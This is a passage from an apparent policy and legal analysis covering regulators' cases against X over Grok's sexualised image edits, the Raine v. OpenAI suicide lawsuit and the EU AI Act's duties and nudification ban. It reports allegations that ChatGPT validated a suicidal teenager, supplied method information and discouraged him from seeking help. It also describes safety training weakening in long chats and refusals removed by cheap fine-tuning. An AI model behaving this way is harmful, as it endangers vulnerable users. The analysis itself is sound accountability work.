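Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January into whether X had properly assessed the risks, protected users from illegal images, and kept children away from pornography. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order payment firms and advertisers to withdraw from a site, or internet providers to block it.

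Ofcom narrowed the case on 14 October, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had found that accounts that had not proved their age could see some age-restricted pornography on X, under specific conditions that had little to do with Grok. X fixed this immediately. Ofcom then set aside the questions about children's access to pornography, without making a finding, to concentrate on illegal content.

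The part of Ofcom's investigation that remains open includes intimate images and CSAM, the reason it opened the case, so Ofcom has not cleared X. If Ofcom thinks X broke the law, it must issue a provisional notice and let the company respond before it decides. Ofcom had not published a notice by 2 December 2026, although it had promised another update before the end of the year.

Other platforms face new demands in the meantime. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. Because these measures target spread, they will help most with images that reach a social network.

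### The European Commission's investigation

The European Commission opened its own case against X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which gives the largest online platforms extra duties to look for and reduce "systemic" risks in their services. The Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to physical and mental well-being among the risks at issue.

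The Commission is also checking whether X carried out a special risk assessment before adding Grok's functions and sent it to the Commission. The DSA requires one when a new function could have a critical effect on a platform's risks. This duty comes closer to safety by design than any other in this episode, because a company can breach it before anyone is hurt. It would have made X's staff write down what might foreseeably happen if strangers could edit each other's photographs.

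According to Vergnolle, X had produced three annual risk reports under the DSA by December 2026, and none of them assessed Grok. One rated the spread of CSAM on the platform as a "low risk item". Vergnolle studied how Grok and X fit together and concluded that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. X might say that Grok is a separate service with its own provider. If the Commission agrees with Vergnolle, platforms will find it harder to leave an AI tool out of their assessments by assigning it to a sister company.

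The Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December. In late 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaches of the DSA unrelated to Grok, including misleading blue checkmarks. Musk is asking the EU's General Court to annul that fine, and in September the US Justice Department applied to support X (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). Vergnolle fears that pressure from Washington could weaken the Grok case too, and asks whether the EU needed its new ban on nudification systems more than it needed to enforce existing law.

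## Suicide lawsuits against OpenAI and the defence of user misuse

In a growing group of lawsuits against OpenAI, the person harmed was the user, whereas most people who misused Grok hurt somebody else. OpenAI has responded that the user misused its product. The best-known case is *Raine v. OpenAI*, which Matthew and Maria Raine filed in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Their son Adam had died by suicide that April, aged 16, after months of conversation with ChatGPT.

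No court has decided what caused his death or whether OpenAI is legally responsible for it. Nearly everything the public knows about the conversations comes from the two sides' court papers.

### What the Raines allege

Adam first used ChatGPT for homework, according to Tech Justice Law (2025), an advocacy group whose lawyers helped bring the case. In the *First Amended Complaint*, his parents allege that by late 2024 he was telling ChatGPT about his anxiety and thoughts of suicide, and that by March he was using it for nearly four hours a day. They also allege that it gave him information about methods, discouraged him from letting his family see how desperate he was, and offered to draft a farewell note.

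The Raines are suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Some of their claims rest on strict product liability, under which a maker is liable for a defective product even if it took care. Others rest on negligence, which requires them to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care. On both grounds, the family claims that the company didn't warn of the risks. They want damages and a court order for new safeguards, such as age verification for every user, according to Law Commentary's *Parents Sue OpenAI, Claim ChatGPT Contributed to Teen’s Suicide*.

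The alleged defects are mostly ordinary product features:

- a memory of personal details, switched on by default;
- a humanlike manner, with expressions of sympathy;
- a tendency to agree with and validate the user;
- replies that invite another message;
- availability at any hour.

A student revising for an exam might like all five, but the Raines argue that together they encouraged a vulnerable teenager to depend on the chatbot and withdraw from people who could have helped.

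Adam's family quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI was describing an update it released in late April 2025, about two weeks after Adam died. The version he used may have had the same fault, but the family will need other evidence to prove it.

### The changes to OpenAI's rules

The Raines' most specific allegation is that OpenAI weakened its own rules about suicide, which have been part of its Model Spec since 2024.

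| Date | Rule | What the Raines say about it |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm | A clear ban on discussing suicide |
| 8 May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch | Let users feel heard, suggest support and crisis services, and don't "change or quit the conversation" | The ban is gone, and ChatGPT has to keep talking |
| 12 February 2025 | Self-harm moves from "disallowed content" to a section on taking "extra care in risky situations" | A second weakening, two months before Adam's death |

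They overstate the first rule. A teenager who describes how he feels isn't clearly asking for content that promotes self-harm, so the 2022 text didn't ban the whole subject. The 2025 version still prohibited ChatGPT from encouraging or enabling self-harm.

Their objection to the instruction never to quit the conversation is more convincing. Someone who mentions a low mood for the first time may feel rejected if the chatbot refuses to talk. But when a user repeatedly returns with suicide plans, it may be safest to end the conversation and direct him to a person. In September 2025, a group of clinicians recommended a response between a bare refusal and an open-ended conversation. They wanted ChatGPT to answer any suicidal statement by immediately saying that it isn't human and can't give the support the user needs, and by directing the user to someone they trust or to 988, the US crisis line.

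If the quoted messages are accurate, ChatGPT also broke the rules that were still in place. It told a suicidal boy that he didn't owe anyone his survival, which is hard to read as anything but encouragement of suicide. OpenAI controlled both the rules and the training that should have made the model follow them, and the fault could lie in either or both.

The family also notes that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April, after the second change. This timing is weak evidence that the change caused the increase, because his crisis was deepening over the same months and he might have written more even without it.

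### OpenAI's answer

In its answer, filed on 25 November 2025, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, as Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reported. The company said ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times. It also said he had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it, and that people he asked for help had ignored him.

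OpenAI also blamed Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, as quoted by TechSpot. Its terms forbid users to seek advice on suicide or self-harm and say they should not rely on what ChatGPT writes. OpenAI argued that a 16-year-old should not have used the service without a parent's consent or bypassed its protective measures (Davies, 2025, *OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused teenager’s suicide, claims 16-year-old misused chatbot*). It attributed the harm partly to Adam's "failure to heed warnings" and partly to other people's failure to respond to his distress, according to a copy of the NBC News report *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*.

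OpenAI added in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family had quoted selectively from the chats. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, so the public cannot read them.

Lawyers for a defendant usually list every defence that might apply, because the court may not let them add one later, so the wording is a poor guide to what OpenAI would emphasise at trial. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, objected that the company was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

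### How far misuse explains it

"Unforeseeable use" is the weakest item on OpenAI's list. The company had published instructions for conversations about suicide since 2022, so it plainly expected them. In September 2025, Altman, its chief executive, guessed in an interview that about 1,500 people a week might talk to ChatGPT about suicide and still die. His guess doesn't tell us how many of them ChatGPT harmed or helped, but it does make the use hard to call unforeseeable.

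The consent rule doesn't help OpenAI much either, because the company apparently did little to enforce it. Adam had a paid subscription, and his parents allege that ChatGPT's memory had recorded his age. A clause against relying on the output makes sense for tax advice, but it would be hard to follow for a teenager who, according to the Raines, had come to see the chatbot as his closest confidant.

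The claim that Adam got around the safeguards is more serious. If someone disguises a question as research for a story, the model may be unable to detect it. xAI makes a similar accusation against the man it is suing. But OpenAI had more evidence than the wording of one question. The Raines allege that its moderation software, which scores each message for signs of harm, flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. They say the weekly number rose from two or three in December to more than 20 by April.

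Only 181 of the 377 messages scored above 50% confidence, and only 23 above 90%. A photograph that Adam sent on the night he died scored zero. Someone looking at any single message might reasonably have hesitated, but the weekly count was much clearer. Whether anyone at OpenAI saw these scores and whether the software could act on the pattern are questions for the trial.

The 100 referrals are also weaker evidence than OpenAI suggests. They show that ChatGPT often detected the danger, but a referral does little good if the chatbot then resumes helping with the plan, as the Raines allege it did. After dozens of referrals had changed nothing, there was reason to try something else.

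Adam could have closed the app or spoken to someone, and OpenAI says he did try to speak to people. He could not set the rules, see the scores or judge how months of sympathetic replies were affecting him. A suicidal crisis also weakens the judgement he would have needed to follow the terms of use. His parents could have stepped in only if they had known about the conversations, and they say they learned of them after his death.

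OpenAI could have changed how the system responded. Many protections work automatically: the software could withhold information about suicide methods, stop flattering the user, show a crisis line or end the conversation once warning signs build up. The Raines point out that ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted text automatically. Having staff read every worrying conversation would be difficult, since ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026. If 0.1% of them showed a pattern like Adam's, staff would have more than 900,000 people to consider each week.

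### Other causes, choice and privacy

OpenAI has stronger arguments than the one based on its terms of use. Suicide usually has several causes, and Adam's risk began long before he used ChatGPT. His family's complaint quotes him saying he had been suicidal since he was about 11. Nobody can know whether he would have died without the chatbot, and chatbots may have saved some people by persuading them to call for help. If companies are liable whenever a user dies by suicide, they may stop their products from discussing suicide at all, even with people who have no one else to talk to.

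This argument makes the case harder to prove but does not settle it. California courts generally ask whether a defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, so the conduct need not be the only cause. A history of suicidal thoughts can even make the allegations more serious, because if the user had told ChatGPT about it, there was more reason for its responses to be careful.

Personal choice matters more when the user was an adult, such as Joseph Ceccanti, who was 48 and whose widow is also suing OpenAI. An adult may want to talk about death without a company ending the conversation, and safeguards for teenagers would not have helped Ceccanti. We normally give a 16-year-old less freedom to take serious risks, and OpenAI accepts this too, since its terms require a parent's consent for users of that age.

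The privacy objection is strongest against alerts. To warn a parent or the police, a company has to examine intimate messages and pass on its inferences, some of which will be wrong. An alert may reach an abusive parent, and a teenager who knows about the alerts may stop confiding in anyone. But privacy is no reason to let ChatGPT discuss suicide methods or discourage someone from seeking help, because OpenAI can change those replies without telling anybody what the user wrote.

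### Why long conversations defeat short tests

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about users in crisis. The company acknowledged that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline at the first mention of suicide but many messages later give an answer that breaks the rules.

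A language model processes the earlier conversation along with the newest message when it writes a reply. After hundreds of sympathetic exchanges, that history may make another sympathetic reply more likely, even when the model's safety training favours a different response. A chatbot's memory feature can carry some of the history into a new conversation.

Repetition would be a problem even if the safeguards didn't weaken. Suppose that each reply to a risky message is safe with probability *s*, and that the replies are independent. The chance of at least one unsafe reply in *n* attempts is

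1 − *s*ⁿ

If a user sends 377 such messages, a model that answers each one safely 99.9% of the time has a 31% chance of giving at least one unsafe reply. At 99.5%, the chance is 85%. Both percentages are calculated as if replies were independent. In practice they aren't, and later replies are more likely to be unsafe if the safeguards weaken over time.

A test of single replies measures *s* only at the start of a conversation, so it misses both problems. The Raines cite results from the safety document for GPT-5, in which GPT-4o scored 100% on instructions for self-harm when testers sent one prompt, but 73.5% when the conversation ran for several rounds. The second test may also have used harder prompts, so we can't attribute the whole difference to length, but the lower score is still a strong reason to distrust the perfect one.

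The family doesn't want to rely much on the explanation that ChatGPT's safeguards wore down over long conversations. They call it a distraction from the rule changes and say that ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning even in a first exchange. If the safeguards wore down, OpenAI needs better training and testing for long conversations. That wouldn't be enough if the rules were wrong, because a model that followed them perfectly for months would still do harm.

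### The measures that followed

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. It also said a reasoning model would handle some conversations that show acute distress. The company has since added age prediction and alerts.

| Measure | Who has to act | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Parental controls | A parent | "Encouraging engagement", but no figure for uptake |
| Alerts to parents | A parent sets them up, OpenAI detects distress, and the parent responds | No known figures for missed or false alarms |
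| Trusted contact for adults (planned in February 2026) | The user names someone, who then has to respond | No known results |
| Age prediction | OpenAI | No known error rate |
| Routing to a reasoning model | OpenAI | No known results |
| Tests that simulate long conversations | OpenAI | Announced without results in February 2026 |

The entries on engagement, trusted contacts and longer tests come from OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

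Parental controls work only if a parent knows that the child uses ChatGPT, finds the settings and switches them on. The Raines call the controls superficial and cite a Washington Post reporter who got past them in minutes. They also say the controls don't alert parents when a child discusses suicide. OpenAI says parents do receive safety notifications. According to Claims Journal, these are sent if ChatGPT detects that a teenager may be in distress, so a child could presumably mention suicide without triggering one. An alert might have told Adam's parents what they didn't know, but only if they had set it up first.

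Age prediction relieves parents of that work. The software estimates whether a user is under 18, and OpenAI can then apply stricter limits, as it does with GPT-6 Astra. An invented example shows why the missing error rate matters. Out of a million accounts, 100,000 belong to minors, and the software recognises 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It therefore flags 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults, so a third of the users under teenage limits are adults, while 10,000 minors get the adult product. OpenAI is likely to hear much more about the wrongly flagged adults, who will complain, than about the missed minors, who have no reason to.

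If the Raines are right that ChatGPT had stored Adam's age, OpenAI needed to use that information rather than predict his age.

Routing requires no action from parents or users, which is an advantage in a crisis. But the software has to detect distress before it can switch models, and the photograph that scored zero suggests it might often fail to.

The clearest outside assessment of ChatGPT for Teens came in October 2026, when Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews products for families, rated it an "unacceptable risk". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) reports that in conversations about suicide, eating disorders and a distorted sense of reality, the product did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. Americans for Responsible Innovation is an advocacy group that wants stricter laws, and it gives no failure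 rate.

OpenAI had reported a month earlier that GPT-6 Astra handled exchanges about self-harm better than its predecessor. Both findings can be true, since a model can improve and still fail too often. Parents can't correct the fault that Common Sense Media found, because no setting makes the model recommend a hotline when it should.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

Strict product liability applies only to products, and courts have often treated software as a service. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the Raines argue that ChatGPT was a product that failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect.

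The leading ruling on this question comes from a lawsuit against another company, Character Technologies, which runs the companion app Character.AI. Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, a federal judge in Florida let her claims over defective design and missing warnings go ahead and rejected the defendants' free-speech argument. The judge was willing to treat the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app itself rather than ideas or expressions in what it wrote.

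Her decision was about whether the claims could proceed, and she made it before either side had proved anything, so Mondaq describes the product question as still open. The decision also does not bind California's courts.

The judge's distinction would help the Raines more with some defects than with others. Memory, age checks, alerts and the lack of a cut-off are app features that a company can change whatever the conversation is about. The sentences ChatGPT wrote to Adam look more like expression. The Model Spec is harder to classify because it is a design decision about what kind of text the model should write.

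*Garcia* won't resolve the question, because the parties settled in January 2026 before the court considered the merits. Character.AI, the company that families sued, filed for bankruptcy that October. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, Disney has offered $20 million to license the company's technology, so the software may remain in use even if the company closes.

### Where the cases stand

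On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court coordinated *Raine* with 11 other California cases against OpenAI (*Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it. Murphy also paused all 12 cases until a coordinating judge took over. Coordination avoids contradictory rulings and repeated requests for the same documents, but a family whose case was ahead of the others has to wait for them.

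Five of the group's first eight cases were over deaths, and two of the dead were minors, according to the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Most of the people involved were therefore adults. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old, and expected them to join the group. There was still no reported ruling on whether OpenAI was responsible for Adam's death.

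A separate federal case is going ahead over Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. In a purely procedural ruling in April 2026, a judge declined to pause the case for the state proceedings, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported.

State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida sued the company and Altman on 1 June 2026, and the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens by disputing OpenAI's page on parental controls with the words "Not so". Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October with separate suits that share lawyers and long passages of text.

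*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states mainly allege that OpenAI promised safety, particularly to parents, but sold a harmful product. The states cite encouragement of suicide, violence and delusions, dangerous medical advice, and age ratings of 12+ and 13+. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. OpenAI responded that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with the states.

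These claims have the same strengths and limits as Virginia's deception claim over Grok. The states also generally don't have to prove what caused a particular person's death, which is the hardest part of the Raines' case. Common Sense Media's assessment could therefore help the states even though it isn't about Adam.

### A duty of care for chatbots

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to impose a duty of care on companies that develop or deploy chatbots. The companies would have to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors, test their products for it and publish the results. Negligence law already requires reasonable care, but the Raines have to persuade a court that OpenAI owed Adam that duty and show what it required. A statute could establish the duty in advance and specify much of what it requires.

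The group mainly argues that companies can abandon voluntary measures when they hinder growth. It says that large AI companies kept only half of the safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. A law would also cover companion apps that have weaker safeguards than ChatGPT and that teenagers may prefer.

One objection is that "reasonable care" is vague. A company that can't tell how much care is enough may ban teenagers, stop its chatbot from discussing suicide or demand identity documents from everyone. Companies also argue that rules about what a chatbot may write restrict speech. The judge in *Garcia* rejected that argument at an early stage, but a higher court could disagree. Lawmakers could reduce these problems by naming specific measures, such as a crisis referral that works late in a conversation, but such a law would quickly become outdated.

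The usefulness of a duty to test also depends on which tests the law requires. Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks such a law would probably have led OpenAI to catch the problems in ChatGPT for Teens before release. GPT-4o's test results are a reason to doubt this, because the model scored 100% on single prompts about self-harm and a company could have published that figure in good faith. The law would have to require tests that use long, realistic conversations, including with simulated users who come back every night, and let outsiders check how the company ran them.

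## How the EU AI Act divides duties among developers, deployers and users

The EU's AI Act assigns many safety tasks in advance, whereas the lawsuits against OpenAI leave courts to decide, after a death, what the company should have done. The Act became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages. The Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing it on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

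### Providers, deployers and everyone else

The Act's two main roles are provider and deployer. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its work. A company that builds another firm's model into an app and sells the app under its own brand is therefore a provider, although most people in the industry would call it a deployer. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) also lists distributors, such as software resellers, which supply systems they neither developed nor imported.

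A homework tutor built on an OpenAI model shows who is who.

| Who | Role under the Act | Examples of duties |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model and inform companies that build on it |
| The company selling the tutor | Provider of an AI system | Tell pupils they are talking to a machine |
| A school using the tutor | Deployer | Help staff learn about AI, and label any deepfakes it publishes |
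| A pupil using it at home | None | None |

The last row follows from the definition of a deployer, which excludes anyone using AI for a "personal non-professional activity". The Act therefore requires an advertising agency to label a deepfake it makes, but not a teenager who makes one for fun, though other laws may still apply.

Deployers have heavier duties, such as human supervision, only for "high-risk" uses like marking exams or screening job applicants. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, complained in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that this prolongs the wait for important safeguards. In the meantime, most of the provisions in effect apply to providers.

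### What makers of general-purpose models must do

General-purpose models can do many tasks, and other companies can build them into products. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission said it would generally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic calculations a computer performs) and it can generate text, or generate images or video from text.

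The Act sets stricter rules for a second category, models with "systemic risk", whose capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. It presumes that a model is in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Open-source model | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documents for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
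| Have a copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test the model, including with deliberate attacks | No | No | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Secure the model against theft and tampering | No | No | Yes |

Open-source developers lose their exemptions if their model has systemic risk. The argument for the exemptions is that anyone can download and examine the model, but the weights don't reveal how the developer filtered its data.

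The duties on ordinary models mostly concern documentation. None requires a developer to remove CSAM from the training data or train the model to refuse any request. Stable Diffusion 1.5 probably took less than 10²³ FLOP to train, so the duties might not apply to a similar model released today.

### Measure 5.1 of the Code of Practice

The Act doesn't specify how a company should reduce systemic risks. That detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drew up for the Commission and published in July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. Measure 5.1 gives examples of safeguards, and the first five cover most of the methods developers already use:

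- The developer can filter and clean the training data.
- It can monitor and filter what goes into the model and what comes out.
- It can train the model to refuse certain requests.
- It can stage access, for example by starting with vetted users, widening access as evidence comes in, or holding back the weights at first.
- It can give other actors tools to reduce the risks themselves.

The last item matters most to downstream companies. A small app maker can't retrain a model, but it can switch on a classifier that the developer supplies.

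A signatory must choose safeguards that suit the model and the way it is released, but doesn't have to use every item. The safeguards must withstand deliberate attacks, including further training meant to undo them. This makes the measure demanding for open-weight models, which people can run without the developer's filters. Kyrychenko and colleagues explain that if the remaining risk is unacceptable, the signatory must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and assess it again.

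Commitment 8 of the Code also requires a company to decide who oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors that work, and who checks it independently. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), these people must get enough staff, money, information and computing power. A safety team of two or three, like the one that reportedly worked on Grok for most of 2025, would be hard to justify under that rule.

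However, the Code was written to address catastrophic risks. Signatories must always examine four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Sexual images are not among the four, though signatories should also look for other risks.

### Who signed, and what signing does

More than two dozen companies had signed the Code by the start of August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, about five months before Grok began producing images on X that digitally undressed people. Meta declined to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

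Signing the Code doesn't change a company's duties under the Act, but it gives the company a recognised way to show that it is meeting them. The Commission has also said that it may count adherence in a company's favour when it sets a fine. Meta, which didn't sign, has to meet the same duties and explain its own methods. In the 2026 amendment, the European Union described the codes as having "limited legal effect" because they grant no presumption of conformity, meaning that a regulator doesn't have to assume that a company that follows the Code is obeying the law. The Code still has more force than the 2024 child-safety pledge, since a signatory that ignores it may also be breaking a law that carries fines.

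### When a company modifies someone else's model

Under the 2025 guidelines, a company that changes a model becomes the provider of the changed version if the change used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original.

Suppose a developer trains an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. A common approximation is six operations per parameter per token:

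6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is an ordinary general-purpose model because its training compute is below 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A third of its training compute is 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations. Another company downloads the model and considers three projects.

| Project | Tokens of further training | FLOP | Share of original | New provider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the refusals with 100 examples | 100,000 | 4.2 × 10¹⁶ | Under a millionth of 1% | No |
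| Adapt the model to legal documents | 1 billion | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.007% | No |
| Retrain it extensively | 6 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 40% | Yes |

In the third project, the company has the four duties of an ordinary provider, but only for its own changes. It has to document the extra training, inform the companies that use its version, have a copyright policy and summarise the data it added. The original developer remains responsible for the original model. If that model posed systemic risk, the company would also have to notify the Commission, test the new version, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

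A company that can't find out or estimate how much computing the original model took to train uses a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP if it doesn't.

The test is easy to apply and spares thousands of small firms from documenting minor changes, but it is a poor measure of danger. The first project in the table is the most likely to hurt somebody, yet it falls below the threshold by a factor of 50 million. The Commission expected few modifiers to reach the threshold at first.

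The Act still applies to the company if it puts the altered model into an app and sells it. The company is then the provider of an AI system, however little computing it used to alter the model, and must comply with the ban on nudification systems.

### The ban on nudification systems

The ban began on 2 December 2026, though some announcements gave 1 December. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not include it. The EU's member governments and the European Parliament each added a version in March 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. By then, Grok had shown that a mainstream product could easily do the same thing as a specialised "nudify" app.

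The ban covers systems that make or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers CSAM. The rules differ between the parties.

| Who | When the ban applies |
|---|---|
| Provider of a purpose-built tool | If the tool is intended to make such material |
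| Provider of a general tool | If such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, and the safeguards are inadequate |
| Deployer | If it uses a system for the purpose of making such material |
| Private person at home | Never, because this person is not a deployer |

A general image tool with adequate safeguards therefore falls outside the ban. INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), from an international network of abuse-reporting hotlines, likewise stresses that the ban does not cover all image generators. But general tools are not automatically exempt. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus*, another law firm's summary, notes that the ban covers general-purpose providers as well as purpose-built apps.

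The safeguards have to prevent the output "reliably", account for foreseeable misuse and correct observed or reported abuse. The European Union lists data cleaning, refusal training, filters, usage restrictions, abuse detection and procedures for acting on complaints in the explanatory part of the amendment. A provider's measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely. A tool wouldn't automatically be in breach because a user tricked it once, but a provider that learned of the trick and did nothing would risk being in breach. A provider will also struggle to argue that its safeguards are state of the art when other companies' systems refuse identical prompts, as they did in Reuters' tests of Grok.

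A tool built to produce intimate images can't rely on filters in the same way, so its maker needs a dependable way to collect and prove the consent of the person depicted. For CSAM, consent is irrelevant, and the only exception is for activities that national law permits, such as criminal investigations. Those activities can include testing whether a system complies with the ban, which would help with the legal problem that American companies described to Thorn.

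The definition of intimate material excludes much of what happened on X. A realistic picture of a woman in an ordinary bikini falls outside the ban, even if she never agreed to it, because no intimate parts are visible. Cartoons and nude pictures of people who don't exist are also excluded. A narrow definition makes the ban easier to defend as a limit on free expression, but someone who finds a bikini picture of herself under her own post will have to rely on other laws.

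The ban excludes private users, which is easy to miss because its text mentions "use" and many summaries repeat the word. A man who uses an app at home to undress his neighbour in a photograph isn't breaking the AI Act, although the app's provider may be. National criminal law governs his conduct, and it differs between countries. British law does almost the reverse, since his request is a crime there but Ofcom can't act against a standalone app.

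The ban applies less clearly to model hosts and app stores. It covers placing a system on the market for the first time, putting it into service, and using it. An app store that passes on somebody else's app does none of these. A model file on its own, such as a small add-on model that imitates a real person, may not count as an "AI system" until someone combines it with an interface. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027, and hosts would benefit if the final version made clear whether the ban covers them.

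### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now demand documents about general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, order providers to reduce risks, and restrict or recall models. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for violating the nudification ban is 7% or €35 million.

The AI Office and national authorities share supervision of AI systems. The AI Office alone supervises systems whose provider also built the underlying model, and any system inside a very large online platform. Grok on X meets both conditions. The Office can inspect a company's offices, order access to a system, make the company's promises binding, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies. National authorities supervise most other systems, including an independent nudify site built on a downloaded model.

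These sites are the weak point. On the day the ban began, *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reported that nine of the biggest were still online and that millions of people in the EU still visited such sites. Most of the largest were accessible in at least two EU countries. Outsiders couldn't verify what safeguards the sites had. A week earlier, 81 members of the European Parliament had raised concerns that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban, according to *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

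The fines may not deter small operators either. For small and medium-sized firms, the Act caps a fine at the lower of the two figures instead of the higher, a rule that Parliament and governments meant to protect honest start-ups. A nudify company with a turnover of €1 million could pay at most €70,000. An order to leave the market would hurt the company more than that fine.

EUbusiness' *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps comes into force* (2026) reported that the Commission had also asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, which lead people to nudify apps, what they were doing to keep those apps off their services. The Commission made the request under the Digital Services Act, the platform law it is also using against X. This is consistent with the gap in the AI Act's coverage of app stores. People can also complain to the authorities or go to court themselves.

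### The cheapest way to prevent harm

The Act places most of the duties on providers. The economic argument for this draws on *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), in which the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. This gives that party a reason to act, whether or not it was most to blame.

The developer is often best placed to build safeguards. In a hypothetical example, a good filter to stop a model from undressing real people in images costs the developer €2 million. If 5,000 companies using the model each built a worse filter for €20,000, they would spend €100 million in total, and in practice some would not build one. The developer also has access to the model's weights and training data, which its customers usually lack.

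The same principle can assign the duty to someone other than the developer. A hospital's staff login, for example, costs very little and identifies users better than the developer could. A full account also has to include the burden on honest users whom a filter wrongly refuses. So the party that can prevent a harm with the least burden depends on the harm, and there may be more than one. If the developer pays for everything, its customers have less reason to be careful.

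Deliberate abuse seems easiest for users to prevent, since they can simply choose not to ask for a fake nude of a classmate. But the threat of liability deters users only if the police can identify them and they respond to the threat. Many are anonymous, and some are children. A developer is easier to find and can pay.

### Context, modification and intent

People who want deployers and users to bear more responsibility point out that deployers know the setting in which the product is used and users know their own intentions. Both can also change the product, and it seems unfair to hold a developer responsible for a version whose safeguards someone else removed.

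The nudification ban partly reflects this argument. A general tool's provider isn't responsible for output that requires "significant technical modification", and a deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the forbidden purpose. But "significant" is hard to apply to open-weight models. Further training on 100 examples is a technical modification that is cheap, well known and foreseeable. If it counts as significant, the makers of open models have little reason under this ban to build safeguards that survive such training. If it doesn't, some may be unable to release their models openly.

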